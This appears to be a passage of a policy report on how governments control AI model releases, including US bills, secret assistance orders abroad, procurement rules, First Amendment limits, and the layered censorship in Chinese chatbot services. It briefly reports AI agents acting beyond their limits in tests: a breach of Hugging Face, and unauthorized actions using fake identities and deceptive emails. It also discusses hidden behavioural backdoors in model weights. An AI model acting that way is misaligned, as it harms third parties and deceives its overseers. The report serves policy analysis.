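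The US approach was closer to licensing in June than it has been since. For eighteen days, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users. The August framework, as described so far, is a review that a company may decline. The White House Accord is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 companies agreed on dates for the accord's safety monitoring and outside audits. But the Commerce Department could send another letter, and nobody has published the conditions under which it would. A cautious company might treat the review as compulsory for that reason alone.

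### What Congress might require

Members of Congress have proposed several replacements for these arrangements. Most would regulate a model's developer in other ways than by approving each release.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training that uses more than $10^{26}$ computing operations | Department of Energy | Test the model, and bar its release if the developer won't take part |
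| FRONTIER Act | Developing a frontier model | A civilian-led federal framework | Oversee risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Order the operator to slow or shut down the system |
| Anthropic's stated position | Technical evidence that a release is unsafe | Not specified | Block the release |

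The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that released a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would ban release only if the developer failed to cooperate, so a model that did badly in the tests would not automatically be banned.

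The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would move oversight to civilian officials. Nolan reports that Trahan has argued AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The original version would also stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to leave stricter state laws in place, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

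The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems after their release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year for the bill to apply. Operators would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and remain able to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Operators that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

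Because of the revenue condition, the law might not apply to a new model on its launch day. If regulators treat each new model as a separate system, it would have no earnings from the previous year. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model and the bill excludes incidents in structured tests.

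Any of these bills could give companies a stronger right of appeal than they had in June. Courts can normally review orders from federal departments under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions made under it from that review. This leaves challengers with narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech claims in its suit that the department exceeded its authority.

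The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government uses. Otherwise, a new law would not help much, because officials could keep sending export letters instead.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported three AI bills from senators, none with a timetable for a vote. Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, but it was still in committee in late November. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, while Trump remains president. The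 law firm Crowell & Moring expects a push for safety rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and India

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Developers of very large models must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published rules with the classified American threshold.

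The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

On March 1, 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory came a week after a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Start-ups protested, and on March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels on unreliable models instead. It was doubtful whether the first advisory was legally binding.

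### The case for a power to block releases

A developer loses sales by delaying a release, while much of the harm from releasing too early falls on others, such as a hospital whose systems a criminal breaks into with the model's help. Voluntary review does little to fix this, because the least careful developer is also the most likely to decline it. The Congressional Research Service lists non-participation among the possible gaps in the June order.

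Nolan reports that the UK institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations during recent security tests. Some involved fake identities and deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not have encountered them in this state. These incidents are evidence that the models can do harm, but like the Hugging Face breach, they happened in testing, so a power to block public release would not have prevented them.

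The argument for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models. A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The August framework exempts open-weight models. For hosted models, a power to order a shutdown after release may often be enough and would interfere less with development. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie in favour of such a power. Guthrie thinks a general pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind China.

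Anthropic also says the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It repeated this position on the day the Commerce Department's letter arrived. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that a president may need a temporary power to block releases.

The events of June also weaken the argument that refusing to pass a law keeps the government out of AI. The Commerce Department had no law written for AI, so it used an export law, acting by letter without a public hearing or published criteria. A statute could limit this power, which officials are already using.

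### Could approval be used to change what a model says?

An official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars can use that power to ask for other things. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" that the administration would secretly demand changes to a model's content before allowing its release. It also imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while a competitor's goes on sale.

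The think tank presents this danger as a possibility and gives no example of such a demand. But the Fable case shows that control over release can change a model's answers quickly. To get the model back online, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a separate program that detects risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had found that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so by its own account it restricted a model under government pressure over something that weaker models could already do.

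The new classifier is a content control, but it concerns hacking, not politics. Anthropic announced it, and users receive a notice when it blocks a request. Officials could demand political controls in the same way, and a company could add them to its model without announcing them.

Narrow criteria would limit officials' power to refuse a model openly. If the law let them block a model only for exceeding a published threshold for cyber abilities, the ministry in the Velm example could not reject a chatbot for mentioning the missing bridge. It would have to claim that the chatbot's hacking abilities were dangerous, and the developer could check that claim by rerunning the test. This protection largely disappears if the benchmark is classified, as it is under the June order, because the developer cannot rerun it.

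Even with a published threshold, officials can pressure a company by delaying approval. They can ask for another week of tests while a competitor launches, and someone can mention Velm over the phone in the meantime. If the company quietly removes the story, the model passes and the file contains only a good hacking score. Delay would be less useful to officials if the company could release the model after a fixed deadline unless they gave written reasons. Limiting their power to shutdowns after a serious incident would also help, because they would no longer have a routine chance to bargain before each launch.

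Courts can correct an unlawful order only if somebody sues soon enough for a ruling to make a difference. In June a customer went to court while Anthropic complied and negotiated, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit began. A developer that expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to settle rather than sue. RUSI points out that without shared standards each company negotiates alone, and one already in conflict with the government has little leverage to refuse. A secret demand is even harder to challenge, because the users who would object don't know it exists.

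Narrow criteria and court review therefore work much better against the misuse of formal powers than against informal requests, for which disclosure rules are more useful. Officials could be required to put every requested change in writing, and an independent body could keep a copy of the model the company submitted. The August framework encourages companies to submit models close to their final form, so the released version should differ little from that copy. If the submitted model gave a full account of Velm and the released one did not, the company would have to explain the change.

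## What legal powers could force a hidden change on a developer, and what limits them?

Britain and Australia have laws that let officials secretly order a company to change its product, and Chinese law obliges every organisation to help the intelligence services. The closest American equivalents are a wiretapping law from 1994 and a statute from 1789 that lets courts order third parties to help carry out their rulings. These laws all predate today's chatbots, so how they apply to an AI model is often uncertain. Most deal with access to data, though officials could try to stretch a few of them to change what a chatbot tells its users. No publicly known case has tested this.

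| Power | Does it reach an AI developer? | What could it require? | May the developer speak about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK technical capability notice | Probably, if it runs a service used in the UK | Access to data | Only with the minister's permission |
| UK national security notice | Probably, if it runs such a service and is in the UK | Any step the minister considers necessary for national security | Only with the minister's permission |
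| Australian technical capability notice | Almost certainly | Help with investigations, including changes to a service | No, apart from totals and legal advice |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Yes | Unspecified "support" | Not if it would reveal intelligence secrets |
| US wiretap-assistance law | Probably not | The ability to intercept calls and messages | Yes, but not about individual wiretaps |
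| US All Writs Act | Possibly | Reasonable help with a court's order | Yes, unless the court seals the case |

### Britain's secret notices

Section 253 of the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, an order to build and maintain the ability to help with warrants. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it. The notice can go to a company abroad.

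The Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* defines "telecommunications operator" to include much more than phone companies. The definition covers providers of services that help people in the UK create, manage or store communications, including communications between a person and a thing. A hosted chatbot receives messages and stores conversations, so it probably qualifies. A developer that only publishes weights for download has a better argument that it provides no such service.

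A notice can impose only the obligations listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. These include being able to intercept communications, hand them over within one working day of receiving a warrant, and, where reasonably practicable, remove encryption the company has applied. An operator may have to be able to intercept the communications of up to one in 10,000 of its UK users at once, which would be 1,000 people for a chatbot with ten million British users. The interception duties don't apply to services with 10,000 users or fewer.

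None of the listed obligations concerns what a service tells its users. If Velm's ministry had this power, it could not use the power to stop a chatbot from mentioning the missing bridge, but with a valid warrant it could read a suspect's questions about the bridge.

The distinction between access and behaviour is less clear for AI agents. The regulations also cover "equipment interference", meaning official hacking of devices to obtain information. An agent that can open a user's files could in principle copy them for the police when a warrant names that user. This would be an access backdoor that works through a hidden behaviour. Whether the regulations allow it is untested.

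Part 9 also contains a wider power, the national security notice, which applies only to operators in the UK. It can require any steps that the Home Secretary considers necessary in the interests of national security, including services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". On this wording, a minister might try to use a notice to make a chatbot mislead a suspected spy. Using one to hide information that would embarrass a minister would be much harder to justify, because a Judicial Commissioner must review whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. A minister also can't use a notice mainly to avoid needing a warrant.

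Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the company and its staff must not reveal the existence or contents of either kind of notice without the Home Secretary's permission. A notice expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds requirements. The company can ask for a review and need not comply during it, but in that time it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants.

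The Home Secretary can enforce these duties through the civil courts. She or he can do so against a company outside the UK only if the notice is connected with interception or communications data, so a foreign developer could probably ignore a notice that concerned only hacking.

### What happened to Apple

The best-known notice went to Apple. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that the Home Office imposed it in January 2025 and that it covered iCloud users' data worldwide. These terms come from a tribunal document based on "assumed facts", which let the judges hear legal arguments in public without confirming what the notice required.

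In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK. This optional feature encrypts files stored in iCloud so that even Apple cannot read them. British users could see that the feature had gone, but, as The Record pointed out, the law would have barred Apple from telling them if a government notice was the reason.

The Home Office also wanted to keep Apple's legal challenge secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused in April 2025 and published the names of the parties and the subject of the case. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In September the Home Office issued a second notice, this time limited to British users, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*. If that date is right, the notice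 will expire in September 2027 unless the Home Secretary renews or extends it.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026. On November 19, the tribunal ruled on whether the government could still refuse to confirm that any notice existed (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the central finding that the government had not shown confirmation would damage national security. The judges then confirmed that the notice existed.

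The Home Secretary provided little evidence. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), she said an investigation had found no government source behind the newspaper reports, but gave no details. She also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had caused harm.

This was a narrow victory for openness. The notice remains in force, its exact terms are still secret, and TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* notes that British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection. The tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, one of Apple's arguments is that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers. If the tribunal agrees, using a notice to force the redesign of an AI service will also become harder.

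The case became public through a leak, and it stayed public because Apple could afford to litigate and had powerful allies in Washington. Freedom of information law did not help, because in February 2026 the UK's information regulator allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). A small AI developer that received a similar notice might attract no attention.

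### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's 2018 assistance law lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, require help it can already give, or require it to build a new capability. The law applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, and to anyone who develops or updates software for such a service, so it covers almost any hosted chatbot. The law may also cover open-weight models, because another clause extends to software that people can install on a computer connected to an Australian network.

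The law covers changes to a service's behaviour more directly than the British regulations do. It covers help such as modifying "any of the characteristics of a service", replacing one service with another, and concealing covert operations. A police force might therefore ask a company to alter the chatbot that one suspect uses. The clause on concealment excludes false or misleading statements, but the law doesn't specify whether a chatbot's misleading answer would count as a statement by the company.

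Agencies can use the two compulsory powers only to protect national security or to enforce laws against serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They still need a warrant for anything that would normally require one.

The main safeguard bans requests or orders that would build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption, or stop a company from repairing one. A weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology, but not if the company introduces it only into technology connected with a particular person. For instance, an agency could seek an altered update for a suspect's phone but could not demand weaker encryption for every phone of that type.

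This ban is hard to apply to AI models. A behavioural backdoor in the weights reaches every copy of the model, which seems systemic, but it might activate for only one person. It may also leave encryption untouched, in which case the ban might not apply. An agency would rarely need to alter the weights of a hosted model, because the company could add an instruction to the system prompt for a single account without affecting anyone else.

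Agencies have rarely used compulsion so far. The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) records 58 voluntary requests in the year to June 2025, 43 of them from the New South Wales police, and no compulsory notices of either kind. These totals cover only police forces and the national crime commission, not the intelligence agencies.

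An agency that can rely on voluntary help has little need to compel it. The secrecy rule covers voluntary requests too, and unauthorised disclosure can lead to five years in prison. A company may still take legal advice and publish how many requests and notices it received over a period of at least six months. A company that receives a proposed order to build a new capability can ask for a review by a retired judge and a technical expert.

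### China's National Intelligence Law

China's law, passed in 2017, is much less detailed. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep the secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand necessary help. Anyone who obstructs the work or leaks its secrets can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct is a crime.

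The law clearly applies to an AI company in China. It does not define what help an agency may demand, so it neither authorises nor rules out an order to add hidden behaviour to a model. A more obvious use would be to demand a foreign user's chat logs.

In 2018 Huawei gave the US telecommunications regulator a legal opinion that Chinese law does not authorise the state to order backdoors in telecommunications equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse. His argument is stronger, because a company would have to take its objection to courts that answer to the Communist Party. But a power to demand help is only evidence that the state could get a backdoor installed, and an auditor would still have to find the backdoor to show that it exists.

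China's intelligence law matters more for secret access and for changes aimed at users abroad than for ordinary political censorship. Officials don't need it for that, because the filing process already lets them question a public chatbot before launch.

### Wiretaps and court orders in the United States

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with legal authority. Regulators later extended it to broadband providers and to internet calls that connect with the phone network. The Act exempts "information services", which probably include a hosted chatbot. It also bars agencies from dictating a system's design and does not require carriers to break encryption for which they hold no key. It does not address changes to a service's output.

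In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and reached information connected with court-ordered surveillance. The episode supports the common objection that whoever builds an access backdoor cannot be sure of controlling who uses it.

The All Writs Act is more open-ended, letting federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their work. In a 1977 case about a telephone company, the Supreme Court considered how closely the company was connected with the investigation, how much the order would burden it, and whether investigators needed its help.

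In February 2016 a court used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected that the order went beyond reasonable help and forced it to write code. The government dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no appeals court ruled. A judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused a similar request, partly because Congress had chosen not to create such a power.

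A prosecutor could seek a comparable order against an AI developer, for example to make a version of a chatbot that quietly questions one suspect, but the outcome is uncertain. A change for all users would be much harder to defend, because the order has to help with a particular case. Apple could fight in public because the order was public, but judges can seal such orders.

### The Clipper chip

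The American government once openly tried to spread an access backdoor. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government offices would each hold half of a copy of that key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in.

With every call, the chip sent a block of data that let investigators identify the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block from forgery. A random fake therefore had a 1 in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, chance of passing, and Blaze could find a working fake in less than an hour on average. The call would then stay encrypted, but investigators could not recover the key.

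The administration never required private companies to use the Clipper chip. It hoped that government purchases and easier export rules would make the chip the standard, but few buyers outside the government wanted it. Free encryption software without a government key was already available, and foreign customers had no reason to buy phones that American officials could tap. Its cipher was also classified, so independent experts could not check it properly. By 1996 the administration had largely abandoned the chip.

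Clipper failed mainly because buyers knew about the key and could choose something else. Blaze's discovery that the system might not work for the police hurt it further. A secret order avoids both problems for the government, at least until somebody leaks it, because neither customers nor researchers know there is anything to reject or test.

### What the government asks for as a customer

A government can also influence AI models by deciding which ones it buys. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to be ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a "dogma" that models should not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily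 find out about them.

The White House budget office issued the implementing memo in December 2025. It tells agencies to put both principles into contracts and to collect documents such as the developer's usage policy and a summary of the model's capabilities and limits. Agencies should also make sure users can report bad answers. They may ask for more about training and testing, but should generally not demand the model's weights. Under the order, a vendor that breaks its contract and fails to correct the problem can lose the sale and have to pay for removing the system.

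On paper, the neutrality requirement discourages hidden changes. An agency that bought a chatbot secretly trained to protect a minister would have grounds to complain. But there is no agreed test for "neutral", so officials can decide which answers count as biased. Most developers also sell versions of the same model to everyone, so a company that retrains its model to keep a federal contract may change the answers the public gets. It could avoid this by changing only the system prompt of the government version.

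The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. To agree, Anthropic would have had to change its usage terms, and might also have had to train the model to refuse less.

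The department could have bought from someone else. Instead, in March 2026, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, DC, with very different results:

- In California, a judge temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair process.
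- In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to pause the second designation, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The government later argued that the California ruling did not affect this case because it involved a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

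The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In other words, the Pentagon feared that the developer itself might make a hidden change. The California judge had found the Pentagon's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, since it kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. Almost any developer that updates its own model could pose the risk the majority described, so the ruling may give officials considerable leverage over other vendors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

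### What the First Amendment protects

The US Constitution limits all these methods. It clearly protects a developer's own criticism of the government, but how far it protects the text the developer's model produces is much less certain.

U.S. courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts have been more willing to uphold secrecy orders to companies. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the gag rules for national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records, partly because the recipient can ask for court review. An American developer might therefore have to keep a lawful order secret for years, though it could challenge the order.

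The government also generally cannot compel people to express its views. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. A developer ordered to train a model to praise the president could rely on this principle, and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as expression. Deciding during post-training what a chatbot should say looks similar. But the Court did not decide how this applies to AI, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that handing such choices to an AI might weaken the claim that they are protected expression.

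The case law on code comes from another dispute over encryption, in which the government insisted that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech, but have given the government more room to regulate what code does when it runs.

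This reasoning is harder to apply to weights than to source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, while nobody can understand an argument by reading billions of numbers. A developer could reply that the weights reflect its choices about what to say. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic ended without a ruling on it.

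Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The parties settled before an appeals court could consider the question. Even if the answers aren't the company's speech, users may have their own claim, because the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information.

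The government has more freedom as a customer, because it can specify what it wants from a product. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that it could not make groups receiving federal money adopt an official view outside the programme it was funding. A rule for the chatbots that civil servants use is therefore easier to defend in court than one that also controls the public version. The law also bars the government from retaliating against contractors for their speech, the principle Anthropic relied on in California.

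The rule against informal coercion from *NRA v. Vullo* would cover an official who threatens a company to make it suppress lawful views. It is less certain whether a chatbot's answers count as such views. Users who sue would also need to show that officials were probably responsible for the change. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a case about pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown this for the restrictions on their posts. Someone who gets an evasive answer from a chatbot would have even less evidence.

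## How is censorship built into a model and the service around it?

A company can control what its chatbot tells people at six points. Before launch, it can filter the training data and use post-training to teach the model to refuse questions or give official wording. After launch, it can add hidden instructions and filter the user's question, the search results and the answer.

### Controls inside the model

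Filtering the training data doesn't make users wait longer for a reply, but it is unreliable. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) considers it practically impossible to exclude everything objectionable from such large datasets. Even if a developer managed it, the model could still make up something objectionable in reply to a harmless question. A search tool can also supply the facts that were filtered out.

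Thorough filtering of training data can make later controls harder. Chinese internet users write "May 35th" for June 4, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. A model trained on no text about the crackdown would probably not connect the phrase with it, and so could not learn to avoid every indirect reference to it. The model would also be worse at Chinese history. A developer therefore has some reason to leave sensitive material in and rely on post-training to stop the model from repeating it.

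Post-training can teach a model to censor a topic with very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its test scores changed little; for example, it solved 81% of 500 maths problems, compared with 85% without the censored answers. The model learned stock refusals more easily than official wording. Ten examples of the same refusal produced censorship 98.5% of the time, compared with 82% for ten official-sounding answers.

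Post-training adds no delay either, but it can make the model less useful. In the same experiment, the censorship spread to other sensitive topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. Censorship through post-training is also unreliable, because a model's output is partly random. Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen five times, in Simplified Chinese, why China had dismissed Foreign Minister Qin Gang. One answer gave a normal rotation of officials as the reason. The other four cited the official announcement and reports of an extramarital affair.

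### Controls in the running service

A hidden instruction in the system prompt is the easiest control to add. An engineer can write "keep to official statements about public works" in a minute and delete it the next day. The extra text adds very little processing time to each message, but the model may ignore the instruction or apply it too widely. Such instructions also leak. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and said an employee had added it without approval.

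An input filter is quick because it usually has only a short question to check, and blocking a question saves the company the cost of answering it. But a crude filter ignores context. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, gave twenty models routine questions about company annual reports, along with extracts from the reports. DeepSeek's filter rejected the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai for all three DeepSeek models tested, apparently because the firm's report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The filter on Moonshot's Kimi models blocked questions about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests, and six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

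These blocks were rare. Spörer's final data contain 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts with Chinese companies' models. That count excludes Moonshot's refusals, which disappeared when he sent the questions by another route. But the refusals were concentrated in questions about a few companies, so an analyst who covers one of them, such as Moutai, would encounter refusals much more often than the average suggests.

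Filtering search results takes longer, because there are several pages to check, and the user loses useful sources along with the banned ones. The five services that Ablove and colleagues tested did not restrict their searches to approved sites. The Great Firewall, mainland China's national system for blocking websites, blocks seven of the 33 web domains that came up most often, including those of Wikipedia and the New York Times. The companies evidently relied on other controls to handle those pages' content.

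An output filter can catch sensitive text however the user phrased the question. But users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the company must either hold the text back until the check is complete, which makes the service feel slow, or display it immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model wrote a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced it with a content security warning.

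### Why companies combine the layers

Each control fails in a different way, and companies can change some much faster than others. The times in this table are rough.

| Control | Delay for the user | Typical failure | Time to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | None | Some copies get through | Months |
| Post-training | None | Answers vary between attempts | Days or weeks |
| Hidden instructions | Very small | The model ignores or overapplies them | Minutes |
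| Input filter | Very small | Misses rewordings and blocks harmless text | Minutes |
| Search filter | Small | Misses new pages | Minutes |
| Output filter | Small, or longer if the service holds text back | The user sees part of the answer | Minutes |

Companies can update a filter the same day a scandal breaks, while post-training can handle questions that nobody thought to put on a list. China's legal standard also pushes companies to use both, since it calls for weekly keyword updates and tests of the model's direct output.

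Developers also risk more by letting a banned answer through, which can bring a penalty, than by blocking a harmless question, which usually just annoys somebody. For this reason, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, expected developers to block more than the state's priorities require. In their tests, Chinese models did refuse some requests that criticised the government without involving protest or other collective action.

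The Velm bridge example shows how the layers work together. Suppose the developer of a hosted chatbot has removed most reports about the missing bridge from the model's training data, but enough copies remain for it to tell the story. One day, 1,000 people ask about the bridge. All figures in this example are invented.

1. The input filter blocks the word "Velm" and stops 600 questions. The other 400 people have written something like "the bridge that the transport ministry paid for".
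2. The service searches the web for these 400. A filter drops the newspaper reports from the results, so the model has only official pages and its training to draw on.
3. Because of post-training, the model gives 280 people a bland paragraph about infrastructure policy.
4. The hidden instruction to keep to official statements produces the same result for another 40.
5. The model starts to tell the remaining 80 people what happened. The output filter reacts to the minister's name and withdraws 60 of the answers.

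Only 20 people, or 2%, got the full account, although no single control stopped more than 75% of the questions or answers that reached it. Most people got an error message, 320 got an answer with no sign that anything was missing, and 60 may have seen the account disappear.

### What five Chinese services blocked in March 2025

Ablove and colleagues measured how often real services block questions, and at which stage. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, a program typed each query five times into each of five services. It started a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the result, and left web search on.

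| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common place of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output, 79% of blocks |
| Kimi | 117 | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 14 | Input, 89% |

Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the queries at least once but only 42% of all attempts (504 of 1,200), so trying each query only once would have made its blocking look less extensive. Doubao's low total counts blocking by the service but not refusals or official-sounding answers from the model, so Doubao could be the least filtered of the five without being the most informative.

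When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five attempts. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. Output blocking was much less consistent, with only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries blocked at that stage every time. This makes sense because an input filter checks the same question on each attempt, while an output filter checks a newly written answer. Output filters most reliably blocked questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive name, such as the one about China's leader.

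Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but the service usually answered them when they were asked in Chinese. The company may maintain a separate filter list for each language.

Excluding questions blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88% of queries when it skipped the search but only 22% when it completed one. The search results may have put more sensitive material into the answers. But DeepSeek itself controlled when to search, and it searched only about 15% of the time, so it may have searched mainly for the riskier questions.

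The researchers had run smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan that February and saw the same blocking methods there. All five services have changed since, so the totals apply only to one week in 2025.

### Telling a filter from a refusal

Some of DeepSeek's filter messages look like the model declining to answer. The difference matters to an auditor because a trained refusal is in the model's weights, while a filter is part of one service.

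A browser receives more than it displays. Ablove and colleagues controlled the browser in their tests, so they could decrypt and record everything that the service sent to it. The order in which things arrived showed where the block had happened:

- After an input block, an error or stock apology arrived before any search results or answer text.
- After a block at the search stage, the browser had often received a list of links but no answer.
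- After an output block, part or all of an answer had arrived, and the service then cut it off or hid it.
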